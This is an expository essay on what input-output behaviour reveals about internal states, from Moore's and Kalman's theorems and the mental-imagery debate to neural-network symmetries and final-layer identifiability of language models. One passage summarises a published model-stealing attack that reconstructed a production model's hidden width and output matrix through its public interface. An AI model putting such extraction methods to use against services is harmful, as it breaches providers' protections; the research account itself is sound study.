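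## What input and output data determine in any system

Engineers and mathematicians also try to work out what is inside a system from its behaviour. For some classes of machine and circuit, they have proved exactly how much an outside observer can find out.

### A box with a button and a lamp

In 1956, Edward Moore studied machines with a finite number of states. Each input moves such a machine to a new state, and the experimenter sees only an output that depends on the state.

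Suppose a box has one button and one lamp, and each press toggles the lamp. A machine with two states would do this. So would a machine that cycles through four states and lights the lamp in every other one. We can't distinguish the two machines by pressing the button, because states two steps apart in the cycle always lead to the same outputs. If we merge the states that no experiment can distinguish, the four-state machine becomes the two-state one.

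Moore proved that all machines that behave alike reduce to the same smallest machine, apart from the names of its states. His theorem assumes that some series of inputs leads from any state to any other, because otherwise an experiment might never reach part of the machine. An experimenter can therefore learn the behaviour and the smallest machine that produces it, but not whether the machine being tested is that smallest one.

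Even this requires assuming a limit on the number of states. After the lamp has switched correctly 1,000 times, the box could still hold a machine with more than 1,000 states that will fail at the next press. An experimenter who knows that the box has at most n states needs fewer than 2n presses to rule out a later failure, because if two machines of that size ever produce different outputs, they do so within that many presses.

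### Kalman's theorem

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved the corresponding result for linear systems, and remarked that his theorem and Moore's concern "the same abstract facts". In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the response, and the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. The state x is a list of numbers, and at each time step the system follows two rules:

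- Update: replace x with Ax + Bu, where u is the input.
- Readout: produce y = Cx.

The matrix A determines how the stored numbers carry over and mix, B how the input enters, and C how the state becomes an output. Kalman wrote his equations in continuous time, but Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese note in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that the results also hold when time advances in steps, which makes the arithmetic easier.

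The most informative experiment is to give a system at rest one brief pulse and record the output. Any other input is a series of pulses of different sizes, so we can predict the response to it from the response to one pulse.

Re-encoding the state as w = Tx, where T is an invertible matrix, changes the matrices A, B and C to TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹. (T is the usual engineering notation for this matrix, but earlier it stood for the whole update rule.) In the original system, the output k steps after a pulse of size 1 is CAᵏ⁻¹B. In the re-encoded system, it is (CT⁻¹)(TAT⁻¹)ᵏ⁻¹(TB), which is also CAᵏ⁻¹B because each T⁻¹T cancels.

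Re-encoding a linear system's internal state with an invertible matrix leaves its pulse response unchanged. Kalman also proved the converse for the smallest systems that produce a given response, which engineers call minimal realisations. Any two with the same pulse response must be related by such a matrix. Input and output data therefore determine everything about a minimal realisation except its internal coordinates.

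### Two memories with one pulse response

Here are two systems that each store two numbers:

| | Independent stores | Linked stores |
|---|---|---|
| First store at the next step | 0.8x₁ + u | 0.6w₁ + 0.2w₂ + 2u |
| Second store at the next step | 0.4x₂ + u | 0.2w₁ + 0.6w₂ |
| Output | x₁ + x₂ | w₁ |

They look like different mechanisms. The independent stores both receive the input, fade at different rates and never affect each other. The linked stores fade at the same rate and feed into each other, but only one of them receives the input, and only that one affects the output. After a pulse of size 1, they hold these values:

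| Steps after the pulse | x₁ | x₂ | w₁ | w₂ | Output of both systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.512 | 0.064 | 0.576 | 0.448 | 0.576 |

The outputs agree at every step because the two sets of variables are related by an invertible change of coordinates, w₁ = x₁ + x₂ and w₂ = x₁ − x₂. If these were models of forgetting, one psychologist could report a fast memory and a slow one, and another a single memory topped up by a hidden reserve. More data of the same kind would not settle their disagreement.

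Two models that differ only by a change of internal coordinates, T, would agree about everything that does not depend on T, including the pulse response and the number of stored values. One stored value would not be enough, because the output would then fall by the same fraction at every step, whereas this output falls to 60% of its value in one step and to 67% of the new value in the next.

The eigenvalues of A are also the same, 0.8 and 0.4. When there is no input, each step shrinks one combination of the stored numbers to 0.8 of its value and another to 0.4. In the independent system, each eigenvalue applies to one store. In the linked system, 0.8 applies to the sum w₁ + w₂ and 0.4 to the difference w₁ − w₂.

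An observer can calculate the eigenvalues from the outputs. With two stores, each output is a fixed combination of the previous two, py + qz, where y is the latest output and z the one before it. The data give two equations:

- 0.8 = 1.2p + 2q
- 0.576 = 0.8p + 1.2q

The solution is p = 1.2 and q = −0.32. The eigenvalues add up to p and multiply to −q, so they are 0.8 and 0.4. *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory* (De Schutter, 2000) surveys methods for building a system with as few states as possible from a series of such outputs.

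Four outputs therefore contain everything an observer can learn about the system, provided the observer knows that it is linear and has at most two stores. The matrices A, B and C have eight entries in total. The data determine four combinations of these entries, and the remaining four degrees of freedom correspond to the four entries of T.

Nothing else can vary, because the matching outputs fix how one system's state relates to the other's. Suppose both systems receive the same inputs, which then stop. The next two outputs are x₁ + x₂ and 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ in one system, and w₁ and 0.6w₁ + 0.2w₂ in the other. Since the outputs agree, w₁ = x₁ + x₂ and therefore w₂ = x₁ − x₂. The same reasoning works for any two smallest systems, because their future outputs determine their states and inputs can bring them to any state.

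### Parts that outputs don't reveal

A real system may have more state variables than its input-output behaviour requires. Kalman's theorem divides a linear system into four parts, according to whether the inputs can affect a part and whether the outputs depend on it. Only the part that meets both conditions contributes to the pulse response. Tether (1970) credits the theorem with clarifying what is involved in translating an input-output description into an internal one.

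One of Kalman's examples is an electrical circuit with a coil in one branch and a capacitor in the other. If their sizes match in the right way and the circuit starts at rest, the current is always proportional to the voltage, as it would be with a single resistor. The coil and the capacitor both store energy, and the circuit's internal state keeps changing, but nobody could discover this from measurements at the terminals.

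Input and output data also can't reveal the route records in Kim and Hallam's network if the readout only adds the stored vectors. The smallest system that fits the data can also have the wrong coordinate frame, as with the simulated animal whose search looked egocentric.

The connections between state variables are no easier to infer. In another of Kalman's examples, a system has four state variables, and only one is both affected by the inputs and visible in the outputs. He writes the system in two sets of coordinates, and some connections between the variables disappear in one of them. The connections can therefore depend on the coordinates even when we know the whole system. To find out which ones physically exist, we would have to look inside the system.

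### The lesson for coordinate frames

Input and output data identify an equivalence class, which is the set of models that give the same output for every input considered. The size of that class depends on which models are assumed to be possible.

In Kalman's terms, path integration takes the animal's steps east and north as inputs and gives its estimated position as output. The stored numbers carry over unchanged and each step is added, so A, B and C are all identity matrices. If the rules are linear and fixed, and the animal stores only two numbers, T can replace the east and north axes with any other two non-parallel axes. The equivalence class then contains exactly the geocentric static-vector codes with two axes.

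Egocentric and polar codes are missing only because the observer assumed they were impossible. Turning geocentric coordinates into egocentric ones takes a rotation that depends on the heading, so T has to change as the animal turns. Turning Cartesian coordinates into polar ones takes a curved map that no matrix can represent. Each looser assumption lets in another frame:

| Models that the observer allows | Codes that fit the data |
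|---|---|
| Two stored numbers, fixed linear rules | Geocentric Cartesian, and any other pair of fixed axes |
| The same, but the rules can change with heading | Egocentric Cartesian as well |
| Nonlinear rules as well | Both polar codes as well, except at home |
| More stored numbers as well | Redundant codes, such as eight memory units |

Under looser assumptions, the smallest system that produces a given input-output behaviour can still be unique apart from its coordinates. *Existence and uniqueness of minimal realizations of nonlinear systems* proves this for a broad class of systems with smooth rules. The new coordinates may be curved, but they must still give different states different values.

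Input and output data determine fewer of a system's internal properties if its rules may change with time. Suppose that a system stores one number, which halves at each step without input. Its outputs fade, and if we assume fixed linear rules, we can conclude that the stored number fades too. But if the rules may change, the system could store the same number multiplied by 4 at the first step, by 16 at the second, and so on, and divide by the same factor before producing an output. The stored number would then double at each step while the outputs faded as before. Kalman noted that the pulse response of a system with changing rules may therefore not determine whether the system is stable.

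### Pictures and descriptions in the mind

Engineers can often justify an assumption such as linearity because they know how a system was built. Psychologists had no such knowledge of mental images, which is partly why Anderson thought behaviour could not show whether people store them as pictures or as descriptions. His theorem covers much more than linear systems, but it only guarantees that a theory of the mind has an alternative that uses a different code and predicts the same behaviour, whereas Kalman's theorem describes all the smallest systems that match a linear system's input-output behaviour.

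This difference helps in assessing Hayes-Roth's reply. He was right that the states of two rival theories need not be related by an invertible function. The picture and description theories that psychologists actually proposed could differ in their predictions, and experiments could then eliminate one. But Anderson needed only one successful translation for each theory. He agreed that experiments could refute a particular model, but added that they would also refute all its equivalents.

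Hayes-Roth also denied that a description theory is equally credible just because it can account for data that support images. This is a good objection to a theory whose supporters adjust it after every surprising result. If picture theorists predict how people will do in five new tasks and description theorists explain the results afterwards, the picture theorists have done better. The objection doesn't work against a complete translation made in advance, because the translation makes the same five predictions.

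Anderson had anticipated part of this. He thought psychologists often believed a picture theory predicted a result when they had in fact relied on unstated assumptions about processes. For example, people take longer with the tilted letters described earlier when the tilt is greater. This seems natural if they are turning a picture, but the picture theory predicts the delay only if it also assumes small, slow steps, because a computer can redraw a picture at any angle in a single step.

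### What response times can settle

Pylyshyn attacked Anderson's argument on different grounds in 1979, and Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). In a later talk, published in *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) draws the main distinction, between weak and strong equivalence. Two theories are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent only if they also describe the same process. Suppose one theory calculates response times from an equation, while another derives them from the number of operations a person carries out. Pylyshyn argues that any psychologist would prefer the second even if both predicted identical times.

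That seems right, but it doesn't defeat Anderson's best cases. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, defines two procedures as strongly equivalent when their intermediate states match one to one, as do the transitions between those states. Anderson's translated theories meet this definition because they go through the same steps in a different code. Response times may therefore help separate a ten-step process from a five-step one, but not a picture from a description that changes whenever the picture does. To separate those, Pylyshyn also needs his idea of a functional architecture, the set of basic operations available to the mind.

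Even counting steps requires an assumption of this kind. Buller describes a 1966 experiment by Sternberg in which people saw a list of one to six digits and then said whether a single digit had been on it. They took longer when the list was longer, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. The usual explanation is that people compare the digit with each item in turn and always continue to the end.

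Suppose a person compares items one at a time, taking 40 milliseconds for each, so that a list of five takes 200 milliseconds. A person who compared all five at once, splitting a fixed processing capacity equally among them, would make each comparison at a fifth of the speed and also finish in 200 milliseconds. The times would match for every list length, and position would again make no difference. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know something about how fast the brain makes a single comparison.

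Buller goes further, arguing that response times can't favour one computational theory over another unless each kind of computational state corresponds to a kind of brain state. This requirement may be too strong, since it could be enough for each operation to take a predictable time, however the brain carries it out. But he is right that some of the evidence has to come from the brain.

### Limits on computation

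A translated theory may also need operations that no brain could perform quickly enough, because a literal translation would have to fit extra decoding and encoding into the time the original theory allows. Anderson admitted that knowledge of physiology might rule out such a speed-up, but thought nobody knew enough to do so.

The format in which a program stores data can greatly affect its response time. If a program stores a thousand numbers in an array, it can look up the last one in a single step. If it stores them as a chain, in which each entry gives only the location of the next, it has to follow the whole chain. Both formats hold the same information, but a program that uses a chain has to run its steps about a thousand times faster to find the last number as quickly. Anyone who knew the speed of a step could therefore use response times to tell the two formats apart.

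Anderson accepted this type of argument, and it led him to suspect that people have three codes, for spatial, verbal and abstract information. Similarly, a version of the programming language LISP had added arrays and strings because its original lists were inefficient for some tasks. But when Anderson looked for the simplest theory, he favoured a single code for everything. The two criteria conflicted, and he thought that at best they might show how many codes there are, not what they are like.

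Efficiency is also a doubtful guide to the brain. If Sternberg's participants did check every item, they kept searching after they had found the digit they wanted. Buller uses this result to argue that we should not reject a theory of the mind just because it describes a wasteful procedure.

An experiment on shapes shows how hard it was to apply such limits. Cooper and Podgorny asked people to recognise polygons with 6 to 24 points, and found that the number of points did not affect how long they took. This suggested that people compare whole pictures at once, since checking a list of points should take longer for a longer list. Anderson objected that the false matches for the more complex polygons had more points out of place, so people could have noticed them by checking a smaller share of the points, without doing more work in total. He suggested moving the same number of points by the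 same amount in every polygon.

Pylyshyn's reply goes further than the other because it identifies the knowledge that would shrink the equivalence class. Pylyshyn also holds that a claim about what is inside the head can be true or false even if nobody yet knows how to test it. This corrects Anderson, who endorsed the feeling that the distinction between two theories becomes almost meaningless when their operations match step by step. The ant example supports Pylyshyn's view, since silencing selected neurons could distinguish two home vectors that produce the same walk.

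Engineers know in advance which basic operations an artificial neural network uses and how its units are arranged. Mathematicians have used such knowledge to prove that the outputs of some networks almost completely determine their weights.

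## What a neural network's outputs fix about its weights and hidden activity

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. Two common activation functions are ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and keeps positive ones, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Engineers choose the architecture (the layers, their widths and the activation function), and training sets the weights and biases.

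As in any system, an invertible re-encoding of a hidden layer leaves the outputs unchanged if the rest of the network changes to match. But most re-encodings are impossible if the network must keep the same architecture. The remaining ones are the network's symmetries, which are changes to its weights that leave every output the same.

### Swaps, sign flips and rescaling

Here is a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

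y = 3 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(2x + 4)

When x is 2, the hidden units have the values 1 and 8, so the output is 3 × 1 + 8 = 11. The table shows two changes that alter the hidden values but not the output.

| Change | New formula | Hidden values at x = 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(2x + 4) | 1, 8 | 11 |
| Swap the two units | ReLU(2x + 4) + 3 ReLU(x − 1) | 8, 1 | 11 |
| Rescale the second unit | 3 ReLU(x − 1) + 4 ReLU(0.5x + 1) | 1, 2 | 11 |

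Rescaling works because multiplying a ReLU unit's total by a positive number multiplies its value by the same number, and dividing the outgoing weight by that number cancels the change. Tanh units can't be rescaled this way, but their signs can be flipped because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). If the units used tanh, the first term could be 3 tanh(x − 1) or −3 tanh(1 − x). At x = 2, the unit's value would be 0.76 in the first network and −0.76 in the second, but both networks would have the same output.

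*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such symmetries for the common parts of neural networks. Ten tanh units in one layer have 3,628,800 possible orders and 1,024 combinations of signs, so about 3.7 billion weight settings compute the same function. Reordering units and flipping their signs make it only slightly harder to find out what the units represent, because each unit in one version of the network still corresponds to a single unit in any other.

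A change that mixed the units would be more serious. Without activation functions, as in Kalman's linear systems, any invertible matrix could mix the units without changing the outputs, as long as the next layer undid the mixing.

ReLU removes most of this freedom because it acts on each unit separately. Suppose two units have totals of 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into (1, 0). If we rotate the totals by 90° first, we get (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The next layer now receives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation has changed what the network computes.

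Mixing is possible again in attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each word draws on the others. (Transformers are the architecture behind most language models.) Attention multiplies each number in one list, the query, by the matching number in another, the key, and adds up the products. Zhao and colleagues explain that any invertible matrix can be applied to the queries without changing these sums, as long as a compensating matrix is applied to the keys. For example, doubling the first number in every query and halving the first number in every key leaves the sums the same. Outputs therefore can't show what a single number in a query represents.

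### Reading weights off a graph

An observer can work out all the weights of the ReLU example from its outputs, except for the order of the units and how each one is scaled. The output is 0 when x is below −2, then rises with a slope of 2 until x = 1 and a slope of 5 after that. The two kinks show where the units switch on. The slope increases by 2 at the first kink and by 3 at the second, and each increase equals a unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight. The observer can't tell whether the increase of 2 comes from weights of 2 and 1 or of 0.5 and 4, because of the rescaling symmetry.

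The observer has to test the right inputs to find the kinks. Between −1 and 0, the output is the straight line 2x + 4, so inputs in that range reveal neither kink.

The network must also have no redundant units. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. If two units do the same calculation and have outgoing weights of 3 and 1, changing those weights to 2 and 2 gives the same output. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) treat such a network as a smaller network embedded in a larger one. They note that for several practical architectures, almost all weight settings avoid this redundancy.

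The first theorems of this kind concerned S-shaped activation functions. In 1992, Sussmann gave conditions under which the smallest such network that computes a function is unique apart from its symmetries. In 1994, Fefferman gave conditions under which the outputs of a tanh network determine its architecture, and its weights up to neuron swaps and sign flips. Vlačić and Bölcskei later covered tanh networks of any architecture. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) summarises that the only redundancy in these networks acts within single layers and comes from the identity tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

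### Why ReLU networks are harder

ReLU networks can be equivalent in more ways. These three all compute the function that is 0 when x is below 0, equals x between 0 and 1, and is 1 above that:

- ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)
- 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x)
- ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x))

The first two networks have one hidden layer and no redundant units, since a function with two kinks needs two units in that layer. But as x increases, the units switch on in the first network and off in the second, so no swap or positive rescaling of units can turn one network into the other. The third network, which Zhang and Bölcskei use as an example, has two hidden layers.

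The second network works only because of an exact cancellation. Reversing the direction of a ReLU unit changes its contribution by a straight line. Here the slopes of the two lines cancel, leaving a constant that the output bias can absorb. Almost any small change to the outgoing weights would break this cancellation.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that outputs can fix the weights of deep ReLU networks. For every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have a width of at least two, there is an open region of weight settings in which the network's function determines all the weights, apart from swaps and positive rescaling of hidden neurons. Because the region is open, a sufficiently small change to the weights stays within it.

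The proof uses the creases in the function, which are the higher-dimensional version of kinks. With two inputs, a first-layer unit switches on along a straight line. A second-layer unit switches on along a line that can bend wherever it crosses a first-layer crease. For example, suppose a network computes

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1)

The outer unit switches on at a crease that follows the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1 where both inputs are positive, the vertical line x₁ = 1 where x₂ is negative, and the horizontal line x₂ = 1 where x₁ is negative. This crease bends where it meets the first-layer creases, and the bends show that it belongs to the later layer.

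In the same example, one first-layer unit switches on along the line x₂ = 0, but an observer can see this crease only where x₁ is greater than 1. Elsewhere on that line the outer unit is off, so the output is 0 on both sides. Grillo and Montúfar therefore construct networks in which enough of the creases remain visible and intersect.

The number of independent quantities that a network's outputs can fix is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has one scale that the outputs cannot reveal. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 weights and biases, so its outputs can fix ten independent combinations of them.

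The "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, not weight settings. For some architectures, Grillo and Montúfar also find open regions where the weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though no unit is removable. So the theorem alone doesn't show that a particular trained network's outputs fix its weights.

It also assumes that the observer knows the architecture and the exact output for every possible input. Users of a language model can enter only text, so they can't smoothly vary the numbers that enter the first layer to trace the creases. Grillo and Montúfar note that even for some ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the number of independent quantities is only partly understood when the inputs are binary. Shahverdi and colleagues list proofs for tanh, sigmoid and certain polynomial activation functions, but only partial results for ReLU. They also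 list some results for attention-based networks, including simplified ones with linear attention.

### Equivalent networks as equivalent formulas

Zhang and Bölcskei do not assume that the observer knows the architecture. They describe all the ways in which two ReLU networks can compute the same function when every input lies between 0 and 1, leaving out certain degenerate networks. To do this, they translate each network into a formula in a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1:

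- "Not x" is 1 − x.
- "x or y" is x + y, with a maximum of 1.
- "x and y" is x + y − 1, with a minimum of 0.

Two networks compute the same function exactly when the axioms of this logic can turn one network's formula into the other's in a finite number of steps. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) corresponds to "not not x", which one of the axioms reduces to x. The basic axioms are enough for networks whose weights and biases are whole numbers, but fractions and other real numbers require additional axioms.

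This describes the equivalence class completely, but the class can contain networks of different depths, so an observer who doesn't know the architecture generally can't work out a ReLU network's depth from its outputs. But the outputs can sometimes rule out a shallower network. Grillo and Montúfar prove that most architectures have an open region of weight settings whose functions no shallower ReLU network with typical weights can compute, whatever its width.

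### The last layer of a language model

A simpler theorem covers the hidden activity of language models. A language model turns a text into a list of numbers, its final-layer representation. It then scores each token (a word or part of a word) on how well it would continue the text. To do this, it multiplies each number in the representation by the matching number in that token's row of a readout matrix, then adds the products. No activation function comes between the representation and the scores, so the representation again has the linear freedom that ReLU removed.

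Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, compare two models that may differ completely before this point. Let h(x) be the first model's representation of text x and U its readout matrix, and let k(x) and V be the second model's. The theorem has three conditions:

- The models give equal scores to every token for every text in the comparison, so Vk(x) = Uh(x).
- Both representations contain d numbers, and both readout matrices have rank d, which means that any change to a representation changes at least one score.
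- The first model's representations of these texts span all d dimensions.

Under these conditions, exactly one invertible matrix G satisfies k(x) = Gh(x) for all the texts.

Because V has rank d, there is a matrix L such that LV is the identity. Multiplying both sides of Vk(x) = Uh(x) by L gives k(x) = Gh(x), where G = LU. Substituting this back gives VGh(x) = Uh(x) for every text x. Since the vectors h(x) span all d dimensions, VG = U. U has rank d, so G must also have rank d and is therefore invertible. G is unique because its values on a spanning set determine it.

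The last two conditions resemble those for the smallest systems in Kalman's theorem.

This example has three tokens and two hidden numbers. The second model is the first with every representation and every readout row rotated 36.9° anticlockwise, which turns (a, b) into (0.8a − 0.6b, 0.6a + 0.8b).

| | First model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of text 1 | (3, 1) | (1.8, 2.6) |
| Representation of text 2 | (1, 2) | (−0.4, 2.2) |
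| Readout row for "tea" | (2, 0) | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Readout row for "coffee" | (1, 1) | (0.2, 1.4) |
| Readout row for "milk" | (0, 3) | (−1.8, 2.4) |
| Scores for text 1 | 6, 4, 3 | 6, 4, 3 |
| Scores for text 2 | 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 6 |

For instance, the rotated model's score for "tea" after text 1 is 1.6 × 1.8 + 1.2 × 2.6 = 6. In the first model, the score for "tea" depends only on the first hidden number, so a researcher might call that number the tea neuron, but in the rotated model both hidden numbers contribute to the score. Both models give the same scores, so a researcher could not use the scores to tell which model produced them.

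G need not be a rotation. For example, multiplying the first hidden number by ten and dividing the first number in every readout row by ten leaves the scores unchanged. The scores therefore don't fix the lengths of representations or the angles between them.

### Probabilities and biases

A language model converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The scores 6, 4 and 3 become about 84%, 11% and 4%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities. If we add (1, 1) to every readout row in the first model, all the scores for text 1 go up by 4 and all those for text 2 go up by 3, but the probabilities stay the same.

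An observer who sees only probabilities can therefore determine just the differences between scores. These still fix the representations up to an invertible linear map if the differences between readout rows span all d dimensions, which requires at least d + 1 tokens. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, point out that GPT-2, an early language model, has about 50,000 tokens, many more than its representation has dimensions. They state essentially the same linear result for probabilities, drawing on earlier work by Roeder and others.

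If the readout also adds a bias to each score, the representations can shift too. In the first model, we could add 10 to the first hidden number for every text, then subtract 20 from the bias for "tea" and 10 from the bias for "coffee", and all the scores would stay the same. So with biases, the two models' representations differ by an affine transformation, which is an invertible linear map followed by a shift. Lee and Kondor prove this by appending a constant 1 to each representation and treating the biases as an extra column of the readout matrix.

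### Earlier layers can differ more

The proof depends on the linear readout, so it covers only the last layer. Suppose two networks have the same final layer, but in a middle layer one represents a position as distances east and north, and the other as a distance and an angle. If their later layers convert both into the same final representation, the networks will produce the same outputs, even though no affine transformation maps one middle layer's representation to the other's.

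Lee and Kondor accept that the relationship between middle layers may be weaker, more complicated or only approximate. To extend their argument, they would have to identify what the later layers require of the earlier ones.

The theorems about weights also cover the earlier layers, but they require much stronger assumptions. Observers must know the architecture, and the weights must lie in a suitable region. If two ReLU networks meet those conditions and compute the same function everywhere, their hidden units match one to one at every layer. Those theorems don't apply to two language models with different architectures, although the final-layer theorem can still apply to them.

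### What a public interface revealed

An observer can also work out from the scores how many dimensions the final representation uses. In the tea example, the score for "coffee" is always half the score for "tea" plus a third of the score for "milk", because all three scores come from two hidden numbers. The observer could use this pattern to build a readout that fits, for instance by treating the scores for "tea" and "milk" as the hidden numbers. The readout rows for "tea", "coffee" and "milk" would then be (1, 0), (1/2, 1/3) and (0, 1). These differ from the original rows only by an invertible linear map, but the observer can't tell from the scores which map it is.

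*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) applied this idea to commercial language models that outsiders could use only through a public interface. The interface returned probabilities for only the top few tokens but let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. By raising the score of one token after another, Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full list of scores for a text. They then collected more lists than the model had hidden dimensions and counted the independent directions among them.

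For two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, this gave widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also recovered each model's output matrix, up to a linear transformation, for less than $20. With that matrix, they could convert the scores for any text into its final-layer representation, up to a matching transformation. The method did not recover anything from the earlier layers.

### When outputs are only nearly equal

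Separately trained models don't give exactly the same scores, so theorems that assume equal scores are useful in practice only if nearly equal scores have similar consequences. Lee and Kondor prove that they do when the scores themselves are close. Suppose the two models' lists of scores differ by a root-mean-square distance of ε across texts, and the second model's readout stretches every direction in the representation by at least a factor of σ. Then a linear map takes the first model's representations to within a root-mean-square distance of ε/σ of the second's.

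The proof repeats the earlier one with an error term. Multiplying the difference between the scores by L gives the difference between k(x) and LUh(x), and L can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most 1/σ. If ε is 0.1 and σ is 2, the representations match to within 0.05. If σ is 0.01, they could be 10 apart, because changes in some directions barely affect the scores. ε also combines the errors across the whole vocabulary, so with 50,000 tokens, an error of 0.01 in each score gives an ε of about 2.2, although a readout with many rows may also have a larger σ.

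Nielsen and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they compare models using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token and averages the results using the first model's probabilities. Unlikely tokens therefore add very little to the average, even if one model makes them thousands of times more likely than the other. The researchers prove that two models can have a KL divergence as small as we like while no linear map connects their representations.

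The construction rearranges the readout rows and moves the representations with them. The version below has four tokens and two hidden numbers. Each readout row has length 10 and points in the direction shown. A text's representation has length 1 and points the same way as the row for the correct next token. The probabilities are for a text whose correct next token is "cat".

| Token | Direction in model 1 | Direction in model 2 | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 |
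|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0° | 0° | 0.99991 | 0.99991 |
| dog | 90° | 180° | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 |
| fox | 180° | 90° | 0.000000002 | 0.000045 |
| owl | 270° | 270° | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The KL divergence is only about 0.00045, and it would fall to about 0.00000004 if the readout rows had length 20. Yet the representations of "cat" texts and "fox" texts point in opposite directions in model 1 and are at right angles in model 2. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so no linear map can turn the first arrangement into the second.

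This doesn't contradict Lee and Kondor, because the two models' scores are far apart. For the "cat" text, the scores for "dog" and "fox" each differ by 10. Both ε and σ are about 14, so the theorem allows an error of 1, which is the full length of the representations. Longer readout rows increase ε and σ equally and leave the bound at 1.

How much near-equality reveals therefore depends on what the observer can measure. An observer who could read the log-probabilities of all four tokens would notice the difference immediately. One who could only sample continuations of the "cat" text would see "dog" about once in 22,000 samples from model 1 and almost never from model 2. With rows of length 20, seeing "dog" even once would take hundreds of millions of samples.

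*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) attributes the problem to these extremely small probabilities. (A logit is a score before softmax.) Under an added boundedness assumption, which excludes such extremes, a small KL divergence does imply that the scores are close and the representations similar. The pessimistic theorem is therefore less worrying for models that keep their probabilities moderate, but it may be right for a language model to make many tokens extremely unlikely.

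Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between models, based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and tokens. If two models are within ε of each other by this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The guarantee weakens as M increases. With 1,000 dimensions, ε would have to be at most 0.00005 to guarantee a dissimilarity of no more than 0.1.

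The pessimistic case can also arise in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and found that some performed similarly well but had substantially different representations. The cause appeared similar to the rearrangement in their proof. In their experiments on synthetic data, however, wider networks tended to learn more similar representations, although the theorems don't require this.

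## Which representations trained networks settle on

A network's symmetries determine which hidden representations it could have without changing its outputs, but each training run produces only one of them. If training favours some representations over others, an observer who knows the training method could guess what the network's hidden activity is like without inspecting it.

### A hidden layer shaped like an elephant

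Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every possible solution for a two-layer linear network. The network multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get its hidden activity, h = W₁x, and its output is W₂h. It has no activation functions, so its behaviour depends only on the product W₂W₁. As in Kalman's linear systems, any invertible matrix Q can re-encode the hidden activity without changing the output. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes h to Qh but leaves the product the same.

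Q does not account for all of the freedom. The training data may vary in ways that are irrelevant to the task, and the hidden layer can carry this variation in many forms as long as the readout cancels it. If some input directions never occur in the data, the weights that respond to them don't affect the training error.

Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom this leaves, using a task in which the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. Each item's input is a random list of numbers, and its target is a list of ones and zeros that marks the branches it belongs to. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the hidden activities for all the items together form the shape of an elephant.

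The elephant also changes which items have similar hidden representations. A common measure of the similarity between two representations is their dot product, which is found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. In the elephant network, these similarities have a clear structure that is unrelated to the hierarchy. Conversely, two networks with the same W₁ and different W₂ have identical hidden activity but compute different functions.

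### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues sort the weights that minimise the training error into four classes, according to what else they minimise. A network with two inputs and one hidden unit shows the difference. Its output is b(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂), and its only training example has x₁ = 4, x₂ = 0 and a target of 16, so any weights with a₁b = 4 fit this example exactly. "Size" in the table means the sum of squares.

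| Class of solution | What has the smallest possible size | Example of a₁, a₂ and b | Hidden activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | nothing further | 0.5, 7, 8 | 2, but any value except 0 is possible |
| Least-squares | the product W₂W₁ | 8, 0, 0.5 | 32, but any value except 0 is possible |
| Minimum representation norm | hidden activity and readout weights together | 1, anything, 4 | 4 |
| Minimum weight norm | all the weights together | 2, 0, 2 | 8 |

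In the third row, the hidden activity times b must equal 16, and the sum of their squares is smallest when both are 4. In the fourth row, a₁ times b must equal 4, so by the same reasoning both are 2.

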